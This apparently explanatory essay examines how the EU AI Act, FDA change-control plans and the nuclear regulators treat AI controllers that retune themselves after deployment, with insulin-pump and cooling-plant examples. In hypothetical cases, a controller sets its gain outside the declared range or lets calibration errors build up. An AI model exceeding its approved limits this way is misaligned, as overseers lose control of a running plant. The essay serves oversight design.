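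Article 15 covers the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of all high-risk systems, but one provision applies only to those that continue to learn after they enter service. Providers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence the inputs for future operations, and must address any that occur with suitable measures.

"Biased" can mean discriminatory, but engineers also use it for an instrument that always errs in the same direction. A controller that calibrates its own sensor creates a feedback loop in which such errors can build up. Suppose it adjusts a thermometer's offset every night, and each adjustment is wrong by 0.1 °C in the same direction. After 30 nights the thermometer is off by 3 °C, although no single adjustment looked large. The next day's control decisions and the next night's calibration both start from the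 false reading.

No court has yet decided whether Article 15 covers such a case. If it does, a second thermometer that the AI cannot adjust would be an obvious measure. The Article also mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to make a system robust, and a Simplex fallback would count as such a plan.

### Changes declared in advance

Article 43 of the EU AI Act requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements, after any substantial modification. Without an exception, a controller that learns could need a new assessment every day. Paragraph 4 therefore exempts systems that continue to learn if the provider determined the changes to the system and its performance in advance and included them in the technical documentation. Recital 128 adds that the initial assessment must have covered those changes.

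A provider might, for example, declare that the controller will keep a gain between 0.8 and 1.5 and hold the water within half a degree of its setpoint. The controller could then retune itself within that range indefinitely. If it set the gain to 1.6, the change would fall outside the exemption, but the plant would already be running on the unassessed setting by the time anybody began a new assessment. The limit therefore has to be enforced by software or hardware that the AI can't alter, because describing it in the document doesn't prevent the change.

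For infrastructure AI, the provider carries out this assessment itself, without an outside inspection body, according to a summary by The Art of Service, a compliance publisher. The advance approval may therefore be the provider's own. Regulators can examine the documentation later, but no independent body has to check the range before the controller starts work.

The Act also leaves unclear whether the exemption for learning covers controllers installed before its rules applied. Its preamble treats a "significant change" to an older system as equivalent to a substantial modification. But the exemption depends on an initial assessment, which an older controller may never have had. The owner could argue that retuning is part of the original design, and a regulator could reply that nobody assessed the changes in advance.

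### An insulin pump that learns its user's needs

US medical device regulation has a similar arrangement, called a predetermined change control plan. A manufacturer submits the plan with the device, and if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises it, the manufacturer can later make the listed changes without a new submission. Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to approve these plans in 2022, and the agency issued final guidance on them for AI-enabled devices in December 2024.

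The plan has three parts. The first describes each planned modification. The second is a protocol for developing, testing and installing it, including the results that the new version must achieve. The third assesses the benefits and risks.

An update under such a plan differs from adaptation during use. The iLet Bionic Pancreas, an insulin pump made by Beta Bionics that the FDA cleared in 2023, adapts during use. A new user enters only a body weight. The pump then takes readings from a glucose sensor, chooses insulin doses every five minutes, and adjusts its dosing to that person over time. Instead of counting carbohydrates, users tell the pump whether a meal is their usual size, smaller, or larger.

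The pump needs no permission to dose a person differently next week, because the adaptation is part of the device that the FDA cleared. Suppose, however, that the manufacturer wanted every pump to learn twice as fast. That would change the adaptation rule itself. A change of that importance would normally need a new submission, unless an authorised plan already covered it. (This is an illustration, not an account of the company's plans.)

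| | Adaptation during use | Update under an authorised plan |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | One person's dosing | The software that determines how pumps adapt |
| Who makes the change | The pump | The manufacturer |
| What somebody tests first | The adaptation rule, before the pump goes on sale | The new version, before it reaches users |

The FDA's guidance allows plans to include updates that software installs automatically, and updates that differ between hospitals or patients, as long as each new version passes a defined test before anybody depends on it. BCOOLER's daily retraining could meet this condition if each new network had to pass the engineers' tests overnight. Gains that change every minute could not be tested before each change, so a regulator would have to judge the rule that changes them.

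Judging a machine's rule for changing its own settings requires testing the machine while it adapts. In a 2022 trial by the Bionic Pancreas Research Group, 219 people used a self-adjusting insulin pump for 13 weeks and 107 continued their usual care. Average HbA1c, a measure of blood sugar over about three months, fell from 7.9 to 7.3 per cent in the pump group and stayed at 7.7 per cent in the other. There were 17.7 severe low blood sugar events per 100 person-years in the pump group and 10.8 in the other, a difference that chance could explain.

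The trial tested the whole adaptive system on 219 people, including whatever combinations of settings the pump arrived at, but it was too small to show how often rare harms occur. An industrial plant is even harder to test because there may be only one of it. Its engineers can't run a similar trial across many plants, so they have to rely on simulation, long trials, and limits that hold whatever the controller learns.

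### The nuclear regulators' shared principles

In September 2024, the nuclear regulators of the US, the UK and Canada published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. It offers principles to developers and operators and creates no new requirements. The regulators want developers to start from established nuclear safety engineering and adapt it where AI raises new problems. They consider the consequences of an AI failure and how much the AI does without people. They also cover human factors, the design of the system around the AI, and the management of the AI throughout its life.

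The French reactor network shows why it helps to consider consequences and autonomy together. A bad output mostly wastes computing time when the network supplies a starting guess to an optimiser, but it can push the power distribution past its limit when the network controls the boron by itself. The second use needs much stronger evidence, even though the network's weights are the same.

These two measures do not show how much a controller changes. A frozen network and one that retunes itself every hour could have the same autonomy and the same consequences of failure, but an inspector can learn much less about the second from a year-old test. The regulators address this in principle by considering the AI's whole life, but they do not set a range within which a reactor controller may retune itself. The learned reactor controllers described earlier have run only in simulation.

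### When every setting is inside its approved range

Approving a separate range for each setting is not enough when the settings affect one another. In the one-variable loop, for example, the error shrinks only while the product bkc is between 0 and 2, where b is the machine's response, k is the gain and c is the scale of the sensor.

Suppose b is 1 and a provider runs two sets of tests. In the first, c stays at 1 while k varies from 0.8 to 1.8, so the product never exceeds 1.8. In the second, k stays at 0.8 while c varies from 0.8 to 1.2, and the product never exceeds 0.96. Every test passes, and the provider declares both ranges safe. The controller later chooses k = 1.8 and c = 1.2:

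1 × 1.8 × 1.2 = 2.16.

The error now grows at every step, with both settings inside their declared ranges.

The remedy here is to limit the product kc. If kc may not exceed 1.5, the controller can still use a gain of 1.8, but only while c is at or below about 0.83. The limit also allows for drift, because b could rise by a third before the loop became unstable. A program can check the product before each change takes effect, and an auditor can confirm from the log that the program did so.

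This works because the formula is known. Where it isn't, engineers would have to test combinations of settings. Testing only the highest and lowest value of each setting takes 4 tests for two settings and 4,096 for the twelve settings that BCOOLER chose. Those 4,096 take about 23 hours at 20 seconds of simulation each. For the Willow processor's 1,582 settings, the number of tests has 477 digits. Even running all these tests would miss a dangerous combination in the middle of the ranges.

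Of these authorities, the FDA addresses the problem most directly. Its guidance asks manufacturers to assess how each modification affects the others and what happens when they make all of them. This is manageable for a short list of planned updates, but much harder for settings that a controller can combine in millions of ways. Article 43 of the EU AI Act requires providers to determine both the system's changes and its performance in advance. A regulator could reasonably read this as covering combinations of changes, though the Article doesn't mention them.

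For a controller with many interacting settings, limits on the result are more practical than limits on the settings alone. The Willow team, for example, judged its agent by counting logical errors. A cooling plant could set a maximum water temperature and a maximum rate of change, measure both with sensors that the AI can't calibrate, and switch to the fallback well before reaching either limit. The cyber agencies recommend a similar approach, with thresholds and alternative sensors. Such limits catch a bad combination of settings only after the controller has tried it, so they protect a plant that warms over minutes much better than a plasma that escapes in milliseconds. On fast machines, the check has to come before the change takes effect.

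Any such approval also depends on the state of the hardware. Limiting kc to 1.5 is safe only while b stays below 1.33. A provider could state that condition alongside the permitted range, require monthly measurements of b, and have the controller return to a lower, tested gain if a measurement is overdue or b rises above 1.2.
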